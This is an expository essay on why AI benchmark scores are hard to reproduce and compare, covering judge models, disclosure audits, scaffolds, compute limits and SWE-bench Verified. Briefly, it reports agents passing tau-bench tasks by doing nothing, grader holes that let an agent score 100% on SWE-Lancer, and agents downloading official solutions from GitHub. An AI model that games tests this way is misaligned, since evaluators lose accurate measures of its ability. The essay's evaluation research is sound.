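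A public rule can also give different scores for the same outputs when it relies on a judge model. These models often generate text partly at random, to a degree set by a number called the temperature. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites research showing that judges repeat the same verdict more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0 but as little as 70% of the time at 1. An outsider who applies such a rule to the same outputs can expect only a similar score, unless the evaluator also publishes the judge's individual grades.

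Reproducing the whole test is even harder. The paper that introduced CyberMetric, a cybersecurity benchmark, specifies random sampling, but its published code always chooses the most likely next token. Berriche and colleagues found that in 274 of 500 cases, switching between the two methods changed whether Primus-Merged got the question right.

An evaluator can publish the scoring rule while keeping the test items private. SecBench reports 47,910 questions, but its developers released only 3,000. They could still disclose how they treat refusals, errors and partial credit across the full set. Outsiders couldn't recompute the full score without the hidden questions and answers, but they would know what counted as success, and an auditor with access could check the result. Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to withhold the rule too, but they don't have to withhold it just to keep the questions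 private.

### An audit of 12 benchmark papers

In May 2026, Moghadasi and Ghaderi published *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*. They examined the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older benchmarks with fixed questions, along with the public code. They scored each on five fields:

- **Benchmark identity:** the version, the subset of items and the grader.
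- **Harness specification:** the scaffold, tools, stopping rule and software environment.
- **Inference settings:** the model, its sampling settings, the date and the number of attempts.
- **Cost:** tokens, time or money.
- **Failure breakdown:** the number of failures of each kind.

Each field scored 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none. The average was 0.38 for the agent benchmarks and 0.66 for the older ones, for which the harness field didn't apply. None of the agent papers disclosed what it cost to run the models. AgentBench scored highest among them at 0.70, while SWE-bench and GAIA each scored 0.20.

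The gap in the averages is probably real for these 12 papers, but two details need correcting. The harness field slightly raises the agent average, which would be 0.36 without it, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the field pulls the average down. They also seem to have scored the cost field inconsistently. MBPP, an older programming benchmark, got full marks for reporting the computing power and emissions of training, but SWE-bench got none for reporting the computing power used to train its own model. Leaving out both fields still leaves a sizeable gap, with averages of 0.48 and 0.71.

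A single auditor scored every paper once, and many of the decisions were close. SWE-bench got 0.5 for inference settings and AgentBench got 1, although both disclosed how they sampled answers and neither named the software that ran the open models. The auditor scored two agent benchmarks from only the abstract and code repository, because the full text failed to load in the format used for the audit. The audit covered twelve papers, which is too few to represent the field.

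The scores measure disclosure, not correctness, and cover much more than the scoring rule. A careful experiment could score 0.20 because its write-up left out details, while a badly designed one could score 1. The auditor found many omissions but no false statements.

### How a judge model produces a grade

Judge models are the hardest part of a scoring rule to disclose fully. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used judge models and 81.3% used exact match, with some using both.

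To grade a response, the software puts the question, the response and a rubric (the grading criteria) into a prompt. The judge model writes a verdict, which the software turns into a number. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) gives an example in which the judge compares two responses and must reply with only "A" or "B". Under one version of the rubric, the judge picks the better response. A stricter version requires it to reject a response for any significant factual error or failure to follow instructions. A detailed travel plan with one wrong train time might therefore beat a brief but accurate plan under the first rubric and lose under the second.

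Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had different judges evaluate the same responses. On LLMBar, a set of 419 difficult comparisons, the smallest Qwen3 judge chose the better response 46.3% of the time, the largest 67.8%, and GLM-5.1 90.0%. Newer judges weren't reliably better. Successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model differed by at most 2.2 percentage points on the datasets of paired responses, and none of the differences was statistically significant. No judge did best on all four datasets, so an evaluator can't choose the best judge without testing candidates on the task.

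The order of the responses also affects the verdict. MiniMax-M2.7 changed its verdict in 14.7% of the LLMBar comparisons when the two responses swapped places. Norman and colleagues, who collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, found that a judge can be very consistent and still have this bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always repeated their verdicts when they were given the same comparison again. But across comparisons shown in both orders, Qwen favoured one position about 69% of the time and Gemini about 63%, while an unbiased judge would choose each position equally often.

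Norman and colleagues also warn that simple agreement with human graders makes judges look too good, because some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of comparisons in MT-Bench, a set of responses that experts had compared, but its kappa was only 0.51. The other judges had similar gaps of 34 to 41 points. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but that correction probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If chance agreement were 50%, Gemini's kappa would be about 0.70, and a kappa of 0.51 would require chance agreement of 69%. The likely reason is that the study left out comparisons that people called ties when it calculated agreement, but apparently included them in kappa, so the two numbers would cover different sets of comparisons.

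Length can have little effect on judges' verdicts in ordinary comparisons and still matter when someone deliberately pads a response. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts, but Yang and colleagues found that adding harmless padding affected about 13% of the MiniMax judges' verdicts and 55% of the smallest Qwen3 judge's. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) also reports that wordiness, paraphrasing and simple formatting changes can affect judges' accuracy.

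Asking the same judge several times doesn't help much if it keeps making the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that the correlation between errors in repeated votes was about 0.95 for the Qwen3 judges on LLMBar. By the design effect formula used earlier for clusters of similar items, five such votes count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.95), or about 1.04, independent votes. As a result, the smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

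The software that reads the verdict can also affect the result. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and one pair's accuracy rose by almost 32 points. But the software recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a judge's first verdict, and it didn't log how often this happened. The researchers acknowledge that they therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the debate.

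### When two judges agree

The *aiXamine* results look much more reassuring. Deniz and colleagues used GPT-oss-120B as their general judge, then rescored the tests with Gemma3-27B. The models' scores in the nine areas correlated at 0.985 between the two judges. This is good evidence that switching between these judges would barely change most of the area scores, but not that either judge is accurate.

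Two judges' scores can be perfectly correlated even when one judge is stricter by a constant amount. Some areas are also much easier than others, so the scores can correlate highly across all areas even if the judges often disagree about which model is better within a single area.

Totals can also hide disagreements about individual responses. Suppose two judges each fail 20 of a model's 100 responses, with no overlap between the two sets. Both would give the model a score of 80% while disagreeing about 40 responses. This matters if a company wants to use one of the judges to block harmful responses one at a time.

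Even if two judges agreed on every response, they could be making the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that juries of judges from different companies gained less accuracy than they would have if their errors had been independent. The only way to detect shared mistakes is to compare the grades with something more trustworthy, such as careful human grading or questions with known answers. In such a test by Norman and colleagues, GPT-oss-120B agreed with 85.4% of the labels in JudgeBench, which are based on objective correctness, and 94.4% of those in RewardBench. It is a fairly good judge, but readers could easily take the correlation of 0.985 to mean that it is almost never wrong.

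### Errors that open code exposed

Grading an agent can go wrong in more ways than grading a single answer, because the grader often has to check what the agent did to a database, website or program. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for finding such failures. Evaluators use it to check whether the tasks require the intended ability, whether the grader recognises success correctly, and whether the benchmark's creators report its limitations. Of ten popular open-source benchmarks, seven had problems with their tasks, seven with their grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

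The researchers estimated the effects of several of these flaws:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | Some tasks are deliberately impossible, and an agent passes them by doing nothing | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests vary the input values but not their shape or layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
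| CVE-Bench (security of websites) | The grader looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | 32.5 points too high |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Websites changed after release, so the grader looks for things that are no longer there | 28 points too low for one agent |

On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that did nothing beat one based on GPT-4o, which scored about 35%. SWE-Lancer didn't protect its tests from the agent, so an agent could score 100% without solving any tasks. SWE-bench Verified's tests accept some incorrect fixes.

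Outsiders could find these errors because the code and results were public, so the errors don't show that open benchmarks are worse than closed ones. Similar errors in a closed benchmark would be much harder for outsiders to find. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used public results for individual items to recalculate scores on five benchmarks without the tasks it had flagged as faulty, and the scores changed enough to affect rankings. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that its creators confirmed, including impossible tasks and graders that rejected correct solutions.

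*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Such an audit can find successes wrongly marked as failures, but not failures wrongly marked as successes.

Sometimes an evaluation records a failure without running the grader. On airline tasks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower than one designed for τ-bench, across the nine models tested with both. Liu found that τ-bench grades a conversation only if it ends in a particular way, and the general agent often ended it differently. HAL had graded only 51% of the general agent's conversations and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the missing ones from the saved records, the general agent's score rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and the gap disappeared.

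Part of that improvement comes from the flaw that Zhu and colleagues found. Most of the newly passed tasks required no change to the database, so an agent could pass them without doing anything useful. On tasks that did require a change, the general agent's score rose only from 0.28 to 0.33, though it had actually completed the 23 extra tasks it passed. The new scores are therefore a fairer comparison of the two agents, but they still overstate how well both would serve customers.

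Liu also found that HAL had counted some model calls twice, which exactly doubled the reported cost of 70 of the 134 runs with usable logs. HAL had disclosed costs, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend, but many of the numbers were wrong. The people who run HAL confirmed the errors within five weeks and added warnings to the website. They left the archived scores and costs unchanged, so anyone who downloads the data without seeing the warnings may not know it contains errors.

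## Why results from different evaluators are hard to compare

The disclosure people need in order to check or use a published score depends on what they are trying to do. They may want to reproduce it from the same outputs, get a similar score from a new run, or compare it with another body's score for a different model. When Liu found that HAL had left conversations ungraded, the saved records were enough to correct the score, but they wouldn't have helped anyone predict how a new set of conversations would go or decide whether HAL's scores are comparable with another leaderboard's.

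| Aim | What evaluators have to disclose | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| **Rescoring** the same outputs | The outputs, the items with their reference answers, the scoring rule and any judge model's individual grades | The scores are identical |
| **Rerunning** the test | The items, the scoring rule, the exact model and its provider, the prompts and sampling settings, the scaffold and tools, the limits on time and computing resources, and the usual variation between runs | The new score is within the usual variation |
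| **Comparing** models that different bodies scored | Everything needed for rerunning, from both bodies, plus evidence that any mismatched settings don't matter | The gap between the models is larger than chance and the mismatches could produce |

Disclosing test conditions isn't enough to make results comparable. If one evaluator allowed ten minutes per task and another allowed an hour, disclosure lets readers see the difference, but they still can't tell what either model would have scored under the other limit.

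Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line, now has version numbers that show how much evaluators have to redo after a change. The first number (the 4 in "4.0.0") goes up when the tasks, tools or computing resources change, and evaluators then have to rerun their models. An increase in the second number means that old outputs only need regrading, and an increase in the third means that old scores are still valid.

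Comparing scores from different versions of a benchmark can be misleading. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing the faults raised agents' scores by up to 12 points, so an agent tested on the new version could look much better than an equally capable agent tested on the old one. The ranking of the 19 agents barely changed (rank correlation 0.958), so the faults had little effect on comparisons within one version.

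### Rescoring and rerunning

Rescoring the same responses gives less consistent results with a judge model than with exact match. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), the judge for Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended user requests, graded identical responses twice. The total score changed by only about a point, but the outcome changed for 21.2% of the requests. That inconsistency may be acceptable to someone who needs only the total score, but it is a problem for anyone trying to identify particular bad responses.

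Judge models also go out of service. *CARE-MH* (2026), a study of benchmarks for mental health models, replaced retired judges with newer ones from the same GPT and Gemini families. The newer judges consistently gave lower scores to the same responses. A score that outsiders could reproduce at publication may therefore become impossible to reproduce once the judge is retired.

A rerun can differ from the original evaluation before the model answers anything. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three models on 14 of HELM's benchmarks and compared the results with the official records question by question. They could not compare results on one benchmark because the data-processing software now ordered the rows differently, so HELM's recipe selected different questions. On another, the official records contained only empty responses from the model Pythia, which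 scored zero, while the rerun produced real responses that earned a little credit. A published list of question identifiers would have prevented the first problem, and saved outputs let them find the second.

Even a perfect copy of the setup will give somewhat different scores. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, and ran each combination ten times. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied at a temperature of 0, which in theory removes the randomness. Rounding and the way servers group requests cause tiny differences, and an agent that takes one different step early on may end up with a different solution.

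These results give a rough idea of how much to trust a comparison based on single runs. If each model's score has a standard deviation of σ between runs, the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of

√(σ² + σ²) ≈ 1.4σ

If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, which is typical of this experiment, the scores of two equally good models, each run once, would differ by more than 4.2 points about one time in 20. Averaging five runs of each model would reduce that threshold to 1.9 points.

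Scores on some benchmarks vary widely between runs of the same setup. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one setup on LiveMCPBench, which has 95 tasks that require software tools. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of this variation came from the agent and some from the judge model, which produces new grading criteria each time. An evaluator who ran the benchmark once and published 76.8% would be reporting a real result, but most reruns would score lower.

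### How often settings reverse a ranking

Two bodies may each choose sensible settings without choosing the same ones. In May 2026, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, measured how often such choices change which of two models looks better. They tested three small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, on five benchmarks related to safety. They varied four settings:

- **Prompt:** four versions, from a bare question to an instruction to reason step by step.
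- **Randomness:** none, or a temperature of 0.3 or 0.7.
- **Solved examples:** none, three or five.
- **Scoring method:** software either extracts an answer from the text the model writes or compares how likely the model considers each possible answer.

Comparing likelihoods doesn't require the model to write anything, so the randomness setting doesn't apply. There are therefore 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 setups with written answers and 4 × 3 = 12 with likelihoods, or 48 in total. The CrowS-Pairs benchmark works only with likelihoods, so it has only 12 setups. Across all the models and benchmarks, that makes 3 × (4 × 48 + 12) = 612 combinations.

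For models A and B, let N₊ be the number of setups in which A scores higher, N₋ the number in which B scores higher, and |C| the number of setups, including ties. Then

flip rate = min(N₊, N₋) / |C|

If A wins in 30 of 48 setups, B wins in 16 and they tie in two, the flip rate is 16/48, so about a third of the setups contradict the more common result. A flip rate of 0 means at least one of the models never wins, and the highest possible value is 0.5.

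If two evaluators picked different setups at random in this example, the probability that they would name opposite winners is 2 × 30 × 16 / (48 × 47), or about 43%, which is higher than the flip rate might suggest.

The table gives the highest flip rate for any pair of models on each benchmark. Three models can finish in six orders, and the last column gives how many of these occurred in at least one setup.

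| Benchmark | What it tests | Setups | Highest flip rate | Orders that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 48 | 0.479 | 5 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 48 | 0.438 | 4 |
| ToxiGen | Recognising implicit hate speech | 48 | 0.354 | 5 |
| XSTest | Needless refusals of harmless requests | 48 | 0.292 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 12 | 0.250 | 3 |

On TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 setups put one pair of models in the opposite order from the majority. On XSTest, a company could have made any of the three models come first, second or last without using an unusual setup. All six possible orders of the models occur on XSTest when the options include a temperature of 0.7, and five occur without it.

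Part of the disagreement comes from mixing the two scoring methods. With written answers alone, the highest flip rate falls to 0.361 on TruthfulQA and 0.250 on BBQ, but it rises slightly, to 0.361, on both ToxiGen and XSTest. Evaluators who agreed on the method could therefore still reach opposite conclusions.

The flip rate doesn't measure the size of each win. On ToxiGen, the models' average scores were 75.7%, 79.8% and 81.1%, which are so close that rankings change easily and calling the models equal wouldn't be far wrong. But the scores also varied widely. Qwen scored anywhere from 14.0% to 69.3% on TruthfulQA, so two evaluators could disagree about whether it was usable.

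The study's history is a good argument for publishing code as well as settings. An early version of the software cut off the ends of long prompts, sometimes including the question. After Li, Fan and Zhuang fixed this and seven other errors, individual scores changed by as much as 51 points. The settings were the same before and after the fixes, so nobody could have found the truncation from a list of settings.

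The models are a serious limitation because they are small and dated, and the researchers compressed them to run on consumer hardware. Compression is probably not the main cause of the reversals, since the three models ranked in the same order as their uncompressed versions in 17 of 18 comparisons. Size may matter more. When the researchers tried larger versions of Qwen and Yi in four setups, the range of scores shrank to less than 7 points on ToxiGen and XSTest but remained at least 27 points on TruthfulQA and 44 on BBQ.

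Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, found similar instability when testing 12 open models with up to 70 billion parameters on 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 setups. gemma4-31b, which came first in the reference setup, scored between 31% and 89% depending on the setup. Four models came first at least once, but two of them did so in only one setup each, by margins of one and three questions. The scoring method mattered more than the prompt or the order of the options. Results are therefore more comparable when evaluators differ only in how they shuffle the options than when one scores written answers and another uses likelihoods.

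### Three harnesses, one benchmark name

The scoring method is easy to overlook because it is often built into the harness. Li, Fan and Zhuang ran an uncompressed Qwen2.5-7B in three popular harnesses and requested the same settings in each: 300 questions, no solved examples and no randomness.

| Harness | TruthfulQA | BBQ | What the harness scored on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM Evaluation Harness | 46.0% | Not included | The likelihood of each answer's full text |
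| HELM | 61.7% | 91.0% | The likelihood of each answer joined to the question |
| Inspect | 67.7% | 68.3% | The likelihood of the letters A, B, C and D |

The largest gaps are 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. Each harness scored something different under the same benchmark name. TruthfulQA is built around popular misconceptions, so a model might assign a higher probability to a false sentence than to a true one, but still choose the letter of the true answer when given all the options. Both results would be informative, but they measure different behaviours.

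The harnesses also drew their own samples of questions and formatted the prompts differently, so the experiment can't separate the causes. Chance differences between samples of 300 questions would usually be less than 8 points, so they could explain the 6-point gap between HELM and Inspect on TruthfulQA, but not the gaps of more than 20 points. Li, Fan and Zhuang conclude that disclosing a configuration isn't always enough for others to reproduce a score. This seems right, because the requested settings were the same and the differences were in the harnesses' code.

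Batzner and colleagues recall that evaluators reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for the LLaMA 65B model on MMLU because they used different harnesses. Their public database of evaluation results records both scores as valid, along with their sources. That is better than choosing one, since neither evaluator necessarily made a mistake.

### Stronger models on simple questions

Current models can be much less sensitive to the prompt. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, looked at how four public code collections test models on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. Each had its own prompt, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When the group tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%.

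That difference was not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied by about as much. Prompts may still have an effect, because the standard error for a score near 77% on 198 questions is about 3 points, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 2 or 3 points. It does rule out anything like Qwen's 55-point range on TruthfulQA for this model and these prompts.

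Developers' published GPQA Diamond scores also mostly agree with independent ones. Epoch AI compared eight developers' scores with its own results, using the best model from each developer that it had tested:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
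| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and the published scores average only 0.7 points higher. Mistral hadn't published a score, so its figure comes from a third party whose results the company endorsed.

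This is good evidence against large-scale inflation on this benchmark. The comparison could have missed smaller inflation, because a gap had to exceed roughly 4 to 6 points, depending on the model, to count as significant. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, which might reflect slightly favourable settings or chance. The comparison covers only one model per company and one public benchmark, which anyone can rerun.

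The results for GPQA Diamond are compatible with those for the small models. A strong model usually reasons before it answers and puts the answer where the scoring software looks for it, so the wording of the prompt has less influence. Evaluators also score strong models on their written answers, so they do not have to choose between written answers and likelihoods. Results for simple questions are therefore reasonably comparable when the model is strong and the evaluators check its written answer against a single correct one.

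### Scaffolds

Agent tests have far more settings than question sets do. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Bjarnason and colleagues found a larger effect for the open model Devstral-2, which averaged 63.5% over ten runs in one scaffold and 34.9% over ten runs in another, a gap too large to be explained by chance.

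Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that for long tasks and models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters more than the model. (Like many researchers, they call the scaffold a harness.) On SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another when run in the same scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points.

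Evaluators can compare models fairly in two ways. The first is to run every model in one scaffold, which gives a clear ranking but only for that scaffold. The second is to run every model in several scaffolds and report how much of the variation comes from the models, how much from the scaffolds, and how much from particular pairings of the two. Testing every pairing takes more runs, but it's the only way to find out whether the ranking depends on the scaffold.

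Many published scaffold effects come from single runs, so they partly reflect chance. Others partly reflect how well the scaffold was connected to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

To separate the effect of the scaffold from chance, Liu and Han tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in three widely used scaffolds and repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold typically altered the outcome of 13% of the tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. They then compared pairs of scaffolds on 445 tasks, using four of the models. In eight of the 12 comparisons, the results ruled out a difference of more than 5 points.

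The exceptions depended on the model. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in a scaffold called OpenCode than in the other two, apparently because OpenCode doesn't continue a response that reaches the length limit. But on the 45 hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in the simpler mini-SWE-agent. An evaluator that used only OpenCode would raise one model's score and lower another's, so a fixed correction for the scaffold wouldn't make its scores comparable with other evaluators'.

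Internet access was an even more important setting. In Liu and Han's early runs, which were online, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official solution from GitHub in 71% of attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked access. If another evaluator allowed access, its scores would partly measure how often agents looked up the answers.

Other studies suggest that scaffolds usually matter less than models. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates the average effects of eight models and four scaffolds across a range of benchmarks. The gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. But the calculation assumes that a scaffold helps or hurts every model by the same amount, so it would miss opposite effects like OpenCode's. The eight models also differed greatly in strength, while buyers and leaderboards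 often compare models that are nearly equal.

Rankings sometimes stay the same across scaffolds, even among leading models. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code kept the same order in three scaffold settings on long AI research tasks. By contrast, *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested 66 combinations of model and scaffold and found that rankings depended on the type of task. It had only one run per task, so some of the changes may be due to chance. A difference in scaffolds seems unlikely to hide a very large gap between current leading models, but it could easily reverse a lead of a few points.

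### Computers and providers

The computer an agent works on can also affect its score. Anthropic noticed that its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of its tasks were failing because of technical errors. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the mismatch to how the two systems enforced memory and processor limits. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the resources Terminal-Bench recommends for it, but the leaderboard's system tolerated brief excesses.

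Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold with six levels of resources, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit. Two different effects were at work:

| Change in resources | Technical errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From the recommended amount to three times as much | Fell from 5.8% to 2.1% | No clear change |
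| From three times as much to no limit | Fell from 2.1% to 0.5% | Rose by almost 4 points |

At first, extra resources mostly prevented crashes in tasks that the agent would have failed anyway. Beyond three times the recommended amount, the success rate rose by more than the fall in errors could explain, because the agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large collection of software and, under a strict limit, run out of memory before writing any of the solution. A model that does the mathematics with basic tools can succeed under the same limit. Strict limits therefore favour agents that use few resources over those that make good use of extra resources, and generous limits do the reverse.

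The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads under 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. Three points is a sensible minimum, but single runs need a higher threshold because two equally good models can differ by more than 4 points by chance. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, and it now allows eight hours for every task so that agents rarely run out of time.

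Results also depend on the provider, the company whose servers run the model. Several companies may offer the same open model, and Epoch AI found differences between providers for every open model it tested on GPQA Diamond. Some providers returned empty or incomplete responses, and some enforced a lower length limit than they advertised. One route to gpt-oss dropped the reasoning-effort setting, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Newer models had more of these problems, which matters because people most want independent scores just after a release.

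These results probably exaggerate the differences that careful evaluators would see, because Epoch AI counted a question as wrong if errors persisted after three retries. For its regular published scores, it normally resolves such errors first, but an outsider can't assume that every evaluator does. Scores can also depend on how the evaluator connects to a provider. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported that its model scored 23 points higher on τ-bench through the company's own interface than through a common standard one.

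Readers can seldom check the conditions behind a score. Batzner and colleagues found that 98% of the individual results in their database didn't name the platform that ran the model. When they gave each of 31 reporting formats equal weight, an average of 27% of results included the platform and 23% included the temperature. The database contains only what people have published or contributed, so these percentages don't represent all evaluations. But with so much missing, a reader who finds two scores for the same benchmark often can't tell whether the conditions matched.

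### Missing benchmarks

Two models may have no published scores on the same benchmark. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded the benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted when they released models in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks across 139 releases. Of those benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release.

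The most popular benchmark, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the releases that the researchers analysed. If developers had chosen benchmarks independently, two randomly selected releases would both have included it about 22% of the time (0.468²). For the 15th most popular benchmark, which appeared in 16% of releases, the figure would be less than 3%. Developers don't choose independently, since they copy one another and tend to repeat their own choices, but the calculation shows how quickly the chance of a match falls as benchmarks become less popular.

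Developers also describe the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that included it presented it as one. Others listed it under reasoning or agent skills. Someone who compared two companies' "reasoning" results could therefore be comparing a programming test with a set of science questions.

Baack and colleagues studied release announcements but not model cards, the more technical documents that often accompany a release. Model cards may contain some of the missing scores, and independent evaluators such as Epoch AI fill other gaps by running several companies' models on the same benchmark. The study also covered only 2025, so the exact percentages may have changed. But a customer who relied on the announcements would often have had no pair of scores to compare, even if each developer had carefully disclosed its scoring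 rule.

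## SWE-bench Verified, from adoption to withdrawal

SWE-bench Verified was an exception to this scatter of benchmarks, because for about a year and a half developers routinely published a score on it when they released a model. OpenAI introduced it in August 2024 and in February 2026 advised other developers to stop reporting it. Its items and tests are public, so people could examine what it covered and how it scored answers, and they found serious problems with both.

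### How a merged code change becomes a test item

The items come from the history of software projects on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code. When somebody reports a fault (an "issue"), a programmer may respond with a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. If the project's maintainers accept the change, they merge it. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws on merged pull requests that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests.

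To make an item, they restored the code to its state before the change. The model receives that code and the text of the issue, and has to write a patch, or set of edits, that resolves it. It doesn't see the human solution, called the gold patch, or the tests. The harness then applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests:

- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch. They check whether the patch fixes the fault.
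- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass both before and after the human change. They check whether the patch breaks anything else.

The model earns the point only if every test in both groups passes. A patch that fixes the bug but fails one of 50 tests scores the same as an empty patch.

Anyone with a model's patches can apply this rule. But programmers wrote the tests to check their own solutions, and a different solution can be just as good. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an issue from the original benchmark, which reports that the software library scikit-learn ignores a setting called "copy". The test requires the patch to produce a warning with specific wording, which the project settled on in a discussion that isn't included in the model's input.

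OpenAI created the Verified version to remove items like this. Three programmers from a group of 93 independently reviewed each of 1,699 items, and OpenAI discarded any item in which even one reviewer found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the items. From the remainder, OpenAI kept as many of the longer tasks as it could and chose the rest at random to reach 500. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed impossible items and not just hard ones.

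### Mostly small fixes to a few projects

In June 2025, Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, examined the benchmark's make-up for Epoch AI:

| Feature | Make-up of the 500 items |
|---|---|
| Language | All Python |
| Projects | 12, with nearly half the items from the web framework Django and over 80% from the five largest projects |
| Type of work | 87% bug fixes, 9% new features, 4% reorganising existing code |
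| Estimated time for an experienced engineer | 39% under 15 minutes, 52% from 15 minutes to an hour, the rest longer |
| Age | Half from 2020 or earlier |

If Django supplies 46% of the items, the formula 1/Σp² gives at most about four effective projects, so the count of 12 projects overstates the set's variety about threefold. The same formula gives 1.3 effective types for the three types of work.

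The time estimates may be too low. Brand and Denain mention a small test in which engineers needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four tasks labelled as taking under 15 minutes. But the tasks require only small code changes. The gold patches in the two shortest time categories change an average of five and 14 lines.

Brand and Denain attribute this narrowness to how the items were chosen. Requiring each pull request to change the project's tests favours small, isolated bugs, and the human reviewers then removed issues with vague descriptions. Both steps made the scoring more reliable but excluded much of what professional programmers do, such as designing a feature from an unclear request.

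A high score is still good evidence that a model can fix small, clearly described faults in well-known Python projects. It is much weaker evidence about a company's private code, which a model won't have seen in training, or about work in other programming languages.

### The audit of 138 hard items

By early 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the items caused the remaining failures. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 items that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each item, and another team checked any problem they found.

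| Main fault | Share of the 138 | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for behaviour that the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| **Total** | **59.4%** | **82** |

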